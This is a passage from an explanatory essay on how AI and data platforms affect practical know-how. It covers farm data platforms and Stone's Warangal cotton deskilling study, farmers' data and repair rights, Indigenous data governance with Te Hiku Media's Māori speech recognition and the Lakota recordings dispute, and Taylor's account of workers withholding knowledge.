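Ford's evidence that this worked is mostly indirect. Ford rose from tenth place in 2025 to first among mainstream brands in the 2026 Initial Quality Study by the research firm JD Power. The ranking comes from outside the company, but it can't be used to separate the veterans' contribution from that of better software or greater care on the assembly line, and Farley gave most of the credit to "old-fashioned hard work". Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. The company says these costs are falling, though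 it still expects to spend more than $1 billion in 2026 and could not say when the number of recalls would start to drop.

One of Ford's AI systems uses smartphone cameras to check hoses and electrical connections in 33 plants. When it finds a fault, it alerts an operator, who can correct the part before it moves down the line. The alert is useful even if the operator never learns how the system detected the fault. In a design review, a junior engineer can ask a veteran why a hose is likely to work loose, argue about it, and look for the same weakness in the next design. Ford has not published any measure of how much its junior engineers have learned this way or how well they review designs without a veteran.

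## What do farm data platforms do to farmers' local know-how?

Campbell and Ford risked losing know-how because experienced people were leaving. Farmers usually stay and keep making decisions while a data platform collects records of their fields. But they may stop learning from those fields, because advice comes from elsewhere and they have less reason or opportunity to work things out themselves.

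### One field, from harvest to prescription

Suppose a maize grower uses John Deere's Operations Center or Climate FieldView, a platform owned by the seed and chemical company Bayer. In spring the planter logs the seed variety, the number of seeds per hectare and its own position. In autumn, sensors in the combine harvester measure the flow of grain and its moisture, and software works out the yield:

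yield = grain flow ÷ (speed × width of cut).

A combine that cuts a strip 9 metres wide at 2 metres a second covers 18 square metres a second. If 18 kilograms of grain pass the sensor in that second, the yield is 1 kilogram per square metre, or 10 tonnes per hectare. Grain takes several seconds to reach the sensor, so the software also shifts each reading back to where the crop grew.

The machines send these records to the platform's servers, and the farmer can add soil tests. If the contract allows it, the company pools this data with data from other farms. Pooling helps when a farm has few relevant records of its own, so a grower who has never tried 90,000 seeds per hectare on sandy ground can benefit from the experience of others who have. The platform then sends back a prescription, a map that sets a seed rate for each zone of the field, and the planter follows it automatically.

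Companies keep their exact methods to themselves, but a simple version would estimate how yield responds to the seed rate and then choose the most profitable rate. Let *r* be the rate in tens of thousands of seeds per hectare, and suppose that in one zone

yield = 2 + 2*r* − 0.12*r*²,

in tonnes per hectare. Yield peaks at about 83,000 seeds. If maize sells for $180 a tonne and 10,000 seeds cost $35, profit peaks at about 75,000, because beyond that point the extra grain is worth less than the extra seed.

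The difficult part is estimating how yield changes with seeding rate. If the farmer has always planted 80,000 seeds, her records cannot show what 70,000 would have yielded. If she plants more thickly on her best soil, a model that does not account for soil quality will attribute the soil's effect on yield to the seeding rate.

### What the maps contain and what they miss

A yield map records the results of a farmer's judgement but few of the reasons. The farmer may have planted a low corner late because the soil was sticking to her boots, but the map shows only the late date and the poor yield. She may have held back on fertiliser because her lease was about to end. If she looked at a crop and decided not to spray it, there may be no record. Much of what Scott called metis consists of such judgements.

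Ten years of harvest data may contain millions of readings, but they cover only ten seasons of weather. Pooling data from neighbouring farms adds more soils, but those farms mostly share the same droughts. Legal Planet's *The Farm Is Not an Algorithm* (2023) describes research by Oane Visser, who interviewed farmers and found that some had not seen the promised benefits. Visser notes that the algorithms can perform poorly when datasets are small or climate change keeps changing the baseline, and argues that a farmer's decades of experience are sometimes more useful in those cases.

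Yield maps show differences that farmers would otherwise miss, since nobody in a cab can reliably see that one strip is yielding half a tonne per hectare less than the next. Farmers also know things about their fields that the software doesn't record, and a farmer who digs in the weak strip may learn something that was missing from both sources.

### How cotton growers in Warangal stopped learning

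The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone began studying cotton growers in Warangal, in southern India, in 2000. Stone (2007), in *Agricultural Deskilling and the Spread of Genetically Modified Cotton in Warangal*, defines agricultural skill as the ability to perform with a technology under variable conditions. Farmers develop it partly through environmental learning (observing how a crop does on their own or a neighbour's land and acting on the result) and partly through social learning (copying people because they are respected or because many others are doing the same). Copying works well if somebody in the chain has evaluated the crop. In Warangal hardly anybody had, and Stone calls this breakdown in learning deskilling.

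He blames seeds that performed inconsistently, products that farmers could not identify, and a market that changed too quickly for them to keep up. In a survey of 37 shops, he counted 125 cotton brands sold over three years. Of the 78 on sale in 2005, only 24 had been on sale since 2003. Some packets did not contain what the label promised, and a local expert told him that one favourite, Bunny, was identical to four other brands. Insect outbreaks varied so much, even within a village, that they hid the differences between seeds.

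The result was a series of local fads. In 2003 a seed company's marketer gave a respected farmer in the village of Gudeppad a free box of a new seed called Chitra, and later brought other farmers to see the crop. Chitra yielded about 15 quintals an acre (a quintal is 100 kilograms), while three of the farmer's four other brands yielded about 14. It became the village favourite the next year. Of 25 growers who gave a main reason for planting it, 16 named that farmer. Farmers in a neighbouring village with the same soils hardly planted it, and by 2005 it had almost disappeared from Gudeppad too.

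Few cotton growers in Warangal tested a seed before committing to it. In 2003, 59 per cent of seed choices there were brands that the farmer had never planted, and about 70 per cent of growers trying something new planted it on all their cotton land. In a classic study of hybrid maize in Iowa, by contrast, farmers first tried the new seed on a median of 30 per cent of their maize land.

Stone's yield figures suggest that a small trial would have taught farmers little. Across 341 plantings, the average yield was 7.9 quintals an acre, with a standard deviation of 3.3. A common rule of thumb is to trust a difference between two brands only if it is at least twice its standard error. With *n* plots of each brand, the standard error is 3.3 × √(2/*n*), so a difference of 1 quintal, like Chitra's, would require about 87 plots of each. Planting both brands side by side would remove some of the variation,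 but the typical grower had only 2 acres of cotton.

In 2005 most villages adopted the same seed, RCH-2-Bt, which was genetically modified to produce an insecticide. It made up 45 per cent of choices, although it cost four times as much as ordinary hybrids. Monsanto, which developed the gene, attributed the seed's popularity to farmers' own experiments. Stone found little evidence of these, but he did not blame genetic modification, because learning had broken down before the new seeds arrived. In Gujarat, farmers bred their own versions of the modified cotton and often bought seed loose, which made small trials easier. He suggests this amounted to "reskilling".

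The anthropologist Stephen Brush, in a comment published with the article, was not entirely convinced that the new cotton and the seed vendors had deskilled these farmers, since they had long had access to new technology. In later work, Stone compared village yields in 2003 and 2007, when rainfall was similar, and found that they had risen 18 per cent with the modified seed, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *New findings in India's Bt cotton controversy*. Farmers can evidently gain from a technology they have not learned to evaluate, but they are in a weak position if the next fashionable seed is a bad one.

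### Does the account carry over to software?

Stone's *Surveillance agriculture and peasant autonomy* (2022) extends the argument to software that uses data from individual farms to take over decisions. Stone thinks this software probably poses no new threat to the autonomy of large industrial farms, many of which have for decades paid outsiders to make decisions. He is more worried about smallholders, who work many things out together, but he acknowledges that this is speculative.

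One of Stone's examples is rice growing in Bali, where farmers traditionally coordinated their planting so that fields lay fallow at the same time, which kept pests down. When outside experts persuaded them to stop coordinating, pest numbers soared. An app that calculated the best planting date for each farm separately could repeat the mistake. Stone also notes that leaders of Digital Green, a non-profit that provides digital advice, justified the need for this advice by saying that farmers relied on intuition and village hearsay, and cited his own research as evidence.

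Farm software can create obstacles fairly similar to those in Warangal. If a platform recommends 75,000 seeds per hectare one year and 82,000 the next, the farmer cannot tell whether the field has changed or only the model, unless the company explains the difference. Cotton growers in Warangal similarly could not tell whether a new brand was an old seed repackaged. But a platform could also keep reliable records of which seed was planted where and compare hundreds of plots, which Warangal lacked. The threat to learning comes from hidden and frequent changes, which a company could avoid.

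Recent field studies report both benefits and harms for farmers. Florez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond profit and planet*, interviewed 24 people at several European sites. Farmers reported less physical strain and better decisions, but also more mental pressure and a growing dependence on technology providers. *Cyborg farmers* (2023), based on 25 interviews with Dutch crop farmers, contractors, researchers and developers, describes farmers who use precision tools while keeping a close relationship with the land. Ogunyiola, Stock and Gardezi (2024) are more critical and argue, based on six focus groups held in South Dakota and Vermont in 2019, that technology firms profit by taking autonomy and control away from farmers.

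Interviews can show that farmers feel dependent on a platform, but not that their judgement has got worse. To test that, researchers would have to ask farmers with and without a platform to assess the same unfamiliar field unaided. Some loss of skill may also be a fair exchange. In *Special issue*, their summary of papers on farm deskilling, Glover and Sumberg (2025) point out that new skills appear as old ones disappear, and that skill can be spread across a network of people and devices. A farmer who relies on such a network may be competent only until the platform subscription ends.

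### Farmers who run their own trials

The best evidence against the claim that these platforms generally deskill farmers comes from farmers who use the same machines to run experiments. The Data-Intensive Farm Management project, which two brothers started at the University of Illinois, built a platform for trials on working farms. In a typical trial, the planter or fertiliser spreader varies its rate across the field in a preset pattern, and the combine measures the yield. Because the pattern does not follow the soil, the trial can separate the effect of more seed from the effect of better soil. "We weren't trying to create an instruction manual," one of the brothers says in the University of Illinois' *From Dirt to Data*. The aim was to let farmers check whether data from their own fields supported their existing ideas.

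On-farm experiments with digital tools are environmental learning with much better instruments. A farmer who finds that extra nitrogen does nothing on her heavy soil can explain this to a neighbour and still use it after changing platforms. The drawbacks are that parts of her field get too much or too little nitrogen during the experiment, and that she may need a researcher to analyse the results. *Farmer-centric On-Farm Experimentation* (Lacoste, Bellon-Maurel and colleagues, 2025) brings together work on digital tools for such experiments in varied farming systems around the world, so the approach is not confined to the American Midwest.

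### Advice by phone

Most smallholders have no combine to collect data, so the platforms that serve them rely on phones. Stone describes a project in the Indian state of Odisha that sent 1.3 million farmers up to 24 messages a week, tailored to their location, crops and irrigation. In another Indian project, farmers submitted photos of their plots and received advice and insurance. The organisers also used the photos to assess whether the farmers were creditworthy.

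Controlled studies show that advice by phone can help farmers. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach reviewed these studies in Science in 2019 and estimated that such advice in sub-Saharan Africa and India had raised yields by 4 per cent and the odds of using recommended agrochemicals by 22 per cent. Most of the advice was ordinary agronomy, without AI. Stone objects to treating the 22 per cent as a success, because companies that sell chemicals also promote these services. His objection is reasonable, since buying more fertiliser is not a benefit in itself. The 4 per cent rise in yields is a real but modest gain, and whether it raises a farmer's income depends on what the extra inputs cost.

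A forecast leaves much more of the judgement to farmers than a message that simply names a seed and a sowing date. In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024), Burlig, Jina and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in 250 villages in Telangana, which now includes Warangal. Some villages received a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers who learned that it would be later than they had expected planted less land, while those who got better news than expected spent more on inputs. The forecast gave farmers information they could not have worked out from experience, and each farmer decided how to use it.

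Many services never have much influence. Stone studied an Indian project in which experts diagnosed cotton problems from photographs. The project won awards, but the evidence that it saved farmers money was dubious, and farmers refused to pay when it tried to charge them. *Not so digital platforms* (2026) examines unused platforms and ill-suited technology among smallholders in Ghana and Kenya. Software that farmers ignore is unlikely to deskill them, though it may use up money that could have paid for a human adviser.

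### Who controls the records, and who controls the model

Platform companies often assure farmers that they own their data. Ruder (2024), in *The 'terms and conditions' of surveillance capitalism*, analyses the companies' data policies and calls this an "illusion of data ownership" that protects the pooled data, which is the valuable part. A farmer can own her field's records and still have given the company permission to combine them with other farmers' records. Suppliers may want the results too. Stone mentions Farm Market ID, which sells suppliers predictions of when particular farmers will be "in need" of their products.

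The American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest farm organisation in the United States, agreed on data principles with other farm groups and technology companies in 2014. Under these principles, farmers own the information generated on their farms, companies should obtain consent by contract, and farmers should be able to retrieve their data. The principles are voluntary, and the right to retrieve data does not cover data that a company has anonymised or pooled.

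The European Union's Data Act is binding and has applied since September 2025 to connected products of all kinds, including tractors and combines. Users can obtain the data their machine generates and have it sent to someone else, such as an independent adviser. The manufacturer needs a contract with the user before using the machine's non-personal data. However, users' right to the data covers raw and lightly processed data, not what a company infers from it with its own complex algorithms.

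A farmer who leaves a platform can take a complete history of her field with her and still be unable to reproduce the advice she used to get. The curve behind that advice may have come from thousands of other farms, and her download contains only her own data. A new adviser could use her records but would need another pool of farm data. Her records may also keep influencing the first company's model after she leaves, because deleting them does not undo the training. Unless farmers owned the pool together, access to the model would require a right beyond downloading her data, such as a right to keep using the model, test it or have outsiders examine it.

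The US Federal Trade Commission, together with Illinois and Minnesota, sued Deere in January 2025 over restrictions that kept farmers and independent mechanics from doing many repairs themselves. Michigan, Wisconsin and Arizona joined the next month. Insurance Journal's *Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions* (2026) reports that Deere settled on 8 July 2026. For 10 years it must give farmers and independent mechanics the diagnostic and repair resources that its authorised dealers have, and it must share new ones once more than half the dealers have access. Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the terms must be "fair and reasonable". The FTC's case page, *Federal Trade Commission, Plaintiff v. Deere & Company, Defendant*, still listed the case as pending in late July.

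The settlement matters for know-how because people learn to repair machines by repairing them, and they can do little repair work on a modern tractor if its fault codes are locked. But the Western Ag Network's *Farmers Gain New Repair Rights in Deere Settlement* (2026) lists Operations Center PRO Service among the resources covered, a repair tool separate from the platform that stores field records. Access to this tool does not include access to the pooled harvest data or to models trained on them. Lipton's *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* (2026) reports that advocates welcomed the agreement, though it also raised questions about why the government had not gone to trial.

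Deere had already agreed in April 2026 to settle a separate class action by farmers, with no finding of wrongdoing. Farm Policy News' *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* (2026) says this deal, which needed a judge's approval, also promised 10 years of access to digital repair tools. It included $99 million in compensation, or roughly $395 per farmer after legal fees, according to 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*. Willie Cade, a longtime repair advocate, objected to the amount and to the claims process, which he said depended on labour-hour data that only Deere holds.

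## Who controls Indigenous and local ecological knowledge once it is in AI datasets?

Indigenous and local ecological knowledge is what people have learned about the land, water, weather and animals of one place by living from them for generations. Much of it is tacit. A farmer who wants her yield data back can usually rely on a contract or a law that treats her as the user, but such rules fit this knowledge badly because a whole community may hold it.

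An Inuit hunter tests new sea ice by striking it with a harpoon. He judges whether it will hold him by how far the point goes in, the colour of the ice, the recent wind and the current below. Aboriginal people in northern Australia light small fires early in the dry season, when the grass is damp enough that the fires go out overnight, so that there is less to burn later. Fishers in Palau know where certain reef fish gather to spawn and on which days of the lunar month.

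This knowledge depends on place and season. A fire that is harmless in May could be disastrous in October. Communities also limit who may know where fish gather, because if every boat knew, a few nights' fishing could ruin the stock. They restrict some other knowledge for ceremonial reasons, or share it only with men or only with women.

The speaker's standing also affects how much people trust what they hear. Kevin Shedlock, a Māori computer scientist, argues in The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* that the meaning of knowledge changes if nobody in the community has vouched for it. He adds that information about a family or tribe is inherently collective, since many people hold it.

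### What a labelled record leaves out

Suppose a researcher records a hunter's remark about sea ice as a row of data with coordinates, a date, a thickness of 12 centimetres and the label "safe". The hunter meant that the ice was safe for a person on foot that morning, with the wind from the north. A snowmobile driver in April might get the answer that 12 centimetres is enough from a model trained on thousands of such rows. Adding columns for wind and vehicle would reduce this error. Adding a column for who may hear the information would have no effect by itself, because a training program uses every row it receives. Somebody would have to remove the restricted rows before training.

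Control also depends on who chooses the labels. In Kakadu National Park in northern Australia, the Traditional Owners, the Bininj/Mungguy, helped to decide what an AI system should count. Para grass, an introduced plant that can grow head high, was a problem in the park's wetlands. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, says it crowds out the wild rice and spike rush that magpie geese eat, and makes it almost impossible for Traditional Owners to reach the wetlands and their food.

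The research team first spent 18 months finding out what the Traditional Owners wanted studied, according to CIO's *CSIRO, Microsoft project combines AI with Indigenous knowledge to protect national parks*. The Traditional Owners chose to monitor magpie geese, turtles and the health of important sites, according to NESP's *Keeping Country healthy in Kakadu National Park* (2020). Territory Q's *Ancient and modern work hand in hand* reports that they also looked at maps of the para grass and advised waiting until late in the dry season to burn the grass and then spray it.

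CSIRO's *AI transforms Kakadu management* describes how rangers guided a drone along a planned route 60 metres above the wetlands, taking thousands of photographs. The team labelled and interpreted the images using Indigenous knowledge, scientific research and Microsoft's image-recognition software, and a dashboard showed the rangers the results. Previously, the rangers had marked sprayed areas by hand in 40°C heat and could not immediately tell what had died or grown back.

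When The Canberra Times published *Microsoft teams up with Kakadu's owners*, burning and herbicide had cleared para grass from about 90 of the roughly 3,500 hectares it had invaded in the park, or less than 3 per cent. Geese, ducks and turtles had returned. The clearing brought the birds back, and the AI helped people see where it had worked. Nobody has shown how much less they would have achieved with ordinary surveys.

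The image model learned to recognise geese and grass, but not why the Traditional Owners chose the late dry season or how they would change the plan after an unusual wet season. They and the rangers still hold that knowledge and use it to direct the work, though they depend on Microsoft for the image-recognition software.

### OCAP, CARE and Local Contexts

Indigenous organisations have developed principles for deciding who should control such data. The First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada promotes OCAP, under which a community owns its information collectively (ownership), has a say at every stage from the research question to publication (control), can see data about itself wherever the data are (access), and physically holds the data or chooses who does (possession). The commentator Downes describes the result as a separate sphere of Indigenous data management, outside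 the Crown's jurisdiction.

Possession is the hardest of these for an AI project to achieve, because someone has to pay for the computers. At the University of Waikato in New Zealand, the computer scientist Te Taka Keegan has developed a Māori voice model and is discussing its guardianship with three tribes instead of releasing it publicly. *Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026) reports that a local company donated the hosting and computing power, but only for a year.

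The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. For a fisheries model, collective benefit would mean agreeing in advance what the fishing community will gain. Authority to control would let a body the community recognises refuse uses of the data, including ones nobody foresaw when the data were collected. Responsibility would require the researchers to report how they use the data and to help local people learn to manage them. Ethics would mean judging possible harms by the community's values, not just the university's.

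The alliance wrote CARE partly in response to the FAIR principles for scientific data (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable). The FAIR principles make data easy to share and combine, but they don't address whether the people described in the data want that.

Local Contexts, a third initiative, provides digital labels that communities can attach to recordings, photographs and datasets. One label is for material that people should use only at certain times of year. Communities can use others to request attribution, rule out commercial use or warn that something is secret or sacred. Each community decides what its labels say. A museum that doesn't yet know the community's wishes can attach a notice saying that Indigenous interests exist.

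The labels restore some of the information about season, permission and standing that a bare record loses, but they mostly rely on readers choosing to respect them. A program that collects text from the web may copy a story without its label. AI companies could choose to filter out labelled material before training, but only if the labels were still attached.

Much of this knowledge is already in published papers without being labelled as such. *IKTRACE* (2026) uses language models to find Indigenous knowledge in academic literature, then has experts check whether the extracts are appropriate and fit Indigenous priorities. It analyses only publicly available papers, but it sends them to commercial models whose internal workings are closed. The communities may also never have agreed to publish the knowledge those papers contain.

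### Why the law protects this knowledge poorly

Copyright protects the particular words, sounds or images used to express an idea, but not the idea itself or a fact such as when fish spawn. It normally belongs to an identifiable author and eventually expires, whereas a community may have refined its knowledge over centuries without any single author. If a researcher writes up the knowledge, the researcher or the publisher usually owns the article. *Speaking Authorship* describes several cases in which outsiders learned a Native language from its speakers, recorded them, and claimed sole copyright in the teaching materials.

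Open-data rules can further weaken a community's control over its knowledge. Once the owner of a recording releases it under an open licence, a company can reuse it without asking the speaker's community. A firm with a data centre can also do much more with free recordings than a village school can. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, argues in *The Kaitiakitanga License* that many Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public data, so simply opening access exposes them to digital colonisation.

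The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises Indigenous peoples' right to control their traditional knowledge. But Te Kotahi Research Institute's *IP Guidelines* (2024) point out that the declaration creates no direct way to enforce such rights.

In May 2024, members of the World Intellectual Property Organization adopted the newest international agreement, a patent treaty on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge. Under the treaty, a company that wants to patent a medicine based on a healer's knowledge of a plant would have to disclose which Indigenous people or local community provided the knowledge. If the company doesn't know, it must name its source, such as a scientific paper or a public database. If it doesn't know that either, it must declare so.

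The duty to disclose applies only if the knowledge was necessary for the invention and the invention depends on it. Patent offices don't have to check whether the disclosure is true. Countries cannot cancel a patent solely because the applicant failed to disclose, though they may impose penalties after granting it if the applicant intended fraud. The treaty itself does not require the applicant to get the community's consent or share any profits.

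The treaty would not apply to training a model on traditional knowledge unless someone applied for a patent on a resulting invention. It would not normally cover a service that used fishers' knowledge to direct trawlers. Even when someone seeks a patent, AI could weaken the disclosure duty. A chemist who gets an idea from a language model may truthfully say the source is unknown, because the model cannot reliably identify which training document the idea came from.

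The treaty will take effect three months after 15 parties join. Overheid.nl's *Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge* lists only four: Malawi, Uganda, Albania and, since July 2026, Peru. Four years after the treaty takes effect, its members must review whether to extend it to other kinds of intellectual property and how to deal with new technologies. Xu (2026), in *The 2024 WIPO Treaty on Genetic Resources*, considers it a step in the right direction but finds its trigger, scope and enforcement unclear.

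### How Te Hiku Media built its own speech recognition

Te Hiku Media acted without waiting for better laws. It is a radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, that belongs to five tribes. Over about 30 years it has built an archive that includes around 1,000 hours of recordings of Māori speakers, some of them elders who grew up with little English at home. Their interviews also contain ecological knowledge. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, describes a part of the archive in which native speakers talk about forgotten plants used for pain relief.

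The radio station Te Hiku wanted to show learners a transcript beside each interview, but few people knew Māori well enough to transcribe the recordings. Automatic transcription would need training data, which was also scarce. The Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports that Te Hiku collected this data by asking people to record themselves reading set sentences, since many learners could read Māori aloud. It offered $5,000 to the community group that contributed most, and contacted dance troupes and canoe-racing teams. In 10 days, about 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings, totaling 310 hours. Te Hiku promised to act as guardian of the recordings while the speakers kept ownership.

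The first model was 86 per cent accurate. A later one reached 92 per cent for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English. Te Hiku measures progress by the word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken.

As the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, the error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) show in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* why a lower rate was not always better. Native speakers in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h". Earlier models handled this pronunciation, but a new one with a lower error rate sometimes wrote "whakamua" (forward) as "haka mua", which makes no sense.

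In a passage of 100 words, this mistake counts as one wrong word and one added word, which raises the error rate by 2 percentage points. A model that made this mistake but recovered three words the old one had missed would still score better. Te Hiku's language specialists noticed the problem and refused to release the model. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had weakened the link between the sound "h" and the spelling "wh". They fixed it by adding about 90 hours of regionally varied Māori and more than 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English.

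### Te Hiku's terms, and the models outside them

Te Hiku's licence is named after kaitiakitanga, the Māori principle of guardianship. According to Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language platform, the licence covers the data and the models and tools derived from them. Users must respect Māori customs and values. Kukutai (2024) notes that they may not use the platform for surveillance, tracking people or building their own collections of Māori. Te Hiku also expects anyone given access to its data to pass any benefits back to Māori.

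New Zealand institutions have taken these ideas seriously. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* makes the licence the default for a government lab's cultural content. RNZ, the public broadcaster, gave Te Hiku access to archived recordings on the condition that nobody profit from them or reuse them beyond what was agreed (RNZ, 2024). But the Pulitzer Center raised doubts about whether Te Hiku could enforce its licence, and a licence does not bind a company that finds Māori speech elsewhere.

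OpenAI did find Māori audio elsewhere. It trained its speech recognition model Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori. That is only about 0.2 per cent of Whisper's data, but more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers recorded in their 10 days. Te Hiku's team asked where the developers had got Indigenous data and who had given them the right to make and release something derived from it (Willison, 2023).

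Te Hiku also objected to how outsiders measured success. FLEURS, a widely used speech test, consists of recordings of people reading Wikipedia sentences translated into many languages. Duncan and colleagues found only four speakers in the Māori part, two of them with poor pronunciation. The translations contained beginners' mistakes, such as using a word for physical or emotional weight to describe heavy traffic. Te Hiku built its own test with 37 speakers, including four born before 1930. As Te Hiku's model improved on those four speakers, its results on FLEURS got worse. A developer who relied on FLEURS would have rejected a change that the community wanted.

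### The dispute over the Lakota recordings

The people who recorded for Te Hiku knew who would keep the recordings and why. Delores Taken Alive, an elder of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe in the United States, began working in 2005 with Jan Ullrich, a linguist who co-founded the Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit that publishes dictionaries, apps and teaching materials. Schafer (2024), in *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials*, reports that after Delores died in 2020, her grandson Ray Taken Alive asked for her recordings. He says Ullrich told him that sharing them would require a grant. Ray began posting his own lessons based on what she had taught him, and soon received a copyright infringement notice.

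The tribe banned the consortium from its lands in May 2022. In October 2024 the tribal council voted to sue for any recordings of its citizens and works derived from them. The case is not about AI, but a claim to derived works could raise the question of whether a model trained on the recordings is a derived work, which courts have not settled.

According to the Lakota Language Consortium's *Motion to Dismiss* (2026), speakers signed releases in return for payment, which the tribe's complaint puts at up to $50 an hour. The earliest release it quotes, from 2007, gives the consortium "unrestricted permission to copyright and/or use, and/or publish" the recordings in any current or future format. The motion also states that the consortium sent the tribe 12 recordings in October 2022, with a free, irrevocable licence to use them.

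The consortium also argues in its motion that the tribe is reading its 2015 cultural resources law too broadly. Under that reading, it says, tribal members would need the council's permission to sell a story they had written or a film dubbed in Lakota. The objection is serious because collective ownership can give officials power over individual members as well as protect a community from outsiders. Communities don't always agree, either. The Oglala Sioux Tribe, which also speaks Lakota, had previously supported the consortium, and most of the consortium's board is Native.

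Even so, the 2007 release shows how weak old consent can be, because its wording may cover training a voice model, which the speakers could hardly have had in mind when they signed. In *Uŋktómi & the Copyrights of the Dakota/Lakota Language*, Ray Taken Alive wants outside organisations that profit from the language to pay royalties to elders and communities, and to lose the power to pass the data on as they wish. Some older collections are already being returned to their communities, and *Nakota communities reclaim audio recordings housed at Indiana University* (BigEagle, 2026) describes one case.

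### How accurately do models reproduce this knowledge?

A model that has learned from such material may still get it wrong. The nearest published tests cover cultural rather than ecological knowledge. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu, 2026) describes a test in six subject areas, built from Indigenous sources in Igbo, a major Nigerian language. Native speakers verified the test. Models answered multiple-choice questions, and people also graded their answers for faithfulness to Igbo knowledge, richness, language and appropriateness.

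The models wrote fluent Igbo but were much weaker on Igbo culture. Uzor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice questions overstated the models' abilities, since a model can often pick the likely option without understanding it. Asking questions in Igbo mostly worsened the language of the answers. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash showed better cultural knowledge when questioned in Igbo. That model is now old, and newer ones may do better.

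Ecological knowledge would be harder to test fairly. Examiners would need to ask about one stretch of coast in one month, and have people with recognised standing there grade the answers. They should also include questions that a model should decline or refer to someone local. Fluency is especially dangerous here because a confident but wrong answer about sea ice could kill someone. Testing an outside company's model on knowledge that a community keeps private could also mean giving that company the questions and the answers.

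### Rescue or extraction?

Supporters of recording have a strong argument that time is short. Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* cites a UNESCO estimate that about 3,000 Indigenous languages could disappear before the end of the century. When the Pulitzer Center reported on Te Hiku, the Makah language of the Pacific Northwest had only about a dozen speakers left. An agreement about ownership cannot bring back what an elder knew if nobody recorded it. Keegan told 1News' *What is real?* (2025) that AI might revive a lost way of speaking if enough recordings exist.

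The technology consultant Karaitiana Taiuru is much more critical. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, he argues that Māori voice recognition is colonisation and commercialisation whoever builds it, including Māori. He believes that traditional warnings about capturing the voice explain why learned elders avoided being recorded. On this view, a better licence would not solve the problem. *Data colonialism and Indigenous languages in AI* (2026), a review of such projects, takes the middle position that they can either repeat colonial patterns or strengthen a community, depending on whether the community has real control.

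Recording an elder and training a model are separate decisions, though the two sides often argue as if they were one. A community can record now, keep the files under its own rules, and decide about training years later. This addresses the argument from urgency without giving an outside company anything. It does not address Taiuru's objection to recording itself, so elders need to be free to refuse. This approach also requires money and skills that small communities may not have. Jason Edward Lewis, who co-organises the Indigenous AI Network, told the Pulitzer Center that most communities are too small to have the good fortune that helped Te Hiku.

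A recording can't replace practice. Te Hiku's transcripts and pronunciation tools are useful because people are learning Māori and speaking it to each other. An archive of advice about sea ice will become less reliable as the climate warms, unless hunters keep travelling on the ice and correcting the archive.

### What a community can withdraw after training

A community that changes its mind about sharing a recording can ask an archive to delete it and a company to leave it out of future training. Neither step undoes training that has already happened. The sure remedy is to retrain the model without the recording, which requires the original dataset and enough computing power.

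In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed retraining OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper without Māori. A member of the site's staff replied that only OpenAI had the dataset, so nobody else could retrain the model that way. He suggested blocking the output instead. Whisper first estimates the probability that the speech is in each language it supports. Setting the probability for Māori to zero prevents Whisper from selecting Māori as the transcription language.

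This changes the model's output but not its weights. OpenAI had also published the weights, so anyone with a copy can run the model without the block. Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's chief technology officer, replied that his side wanted to know what the data were, where they came from and how OpenAI had obtained them, and was not asking for the data themselves. Without that information, a community may not know what to ask a company to remove.

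Researchers are also developing machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. This takes less computation than retraining but is harder to verify, and Shone and Dunlap's tests suggest that many methods hide knowledge instead of removing it. Removal is especially difficult if the same knowledge appears in many documents, because removing one elder's account doesn't remove what the model learned from other people's retellings.

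Developers can make withdrawal much easier if they plan for it. They can divide the training data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. Removing a recording then means retraining only one of the 20 models. They can also train a small add-on on a community's data and delete it later without changing the main model. Or they can keep the knowledge out of the model's weights and store it in documents that an assistant looks up when someone with permission asks. If the community removes a document, later answers can't draw on it unless someone has also used it for training. None of these methods can recall an answer that someone has already saved, such as the location of a spawning ground.

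## Will workers teach the systems meant to replace them?

A community that wants to keep its knowledge private can refuse to let anyone record it. Employees can rarely refuse, but they have some control over what a recording of their work shows. They can settle a problem by phone instead of in a logged chat, or leave the reason for a decision out of a report. An employer's ability to capture know-how therefore depends partly on whether employees want to help.

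### Taylor and the men who went slow

Frederick Taylor faced this problem more than a century ago. As The Straits Times recounts, he sent managers onto factory floors with stopwatches and notebooks to record every stage of every job. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he complained of "soldiering", in which workmen deliberately worked slowly so that employers would not learn how fast a job could be done.

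He also knew why they did it. Many employers paid by the piece, and cut the price once they saw that workers could produce more. Suppose a man earns $2 a day by making 10 pieces at 20 cents each, and then finds a way to make 20. If his employer cuts the price to 11 cents, he makes twice as many pieces for an extra 20 cents a day. After that, he has good reason to keep his next improvement to himself.

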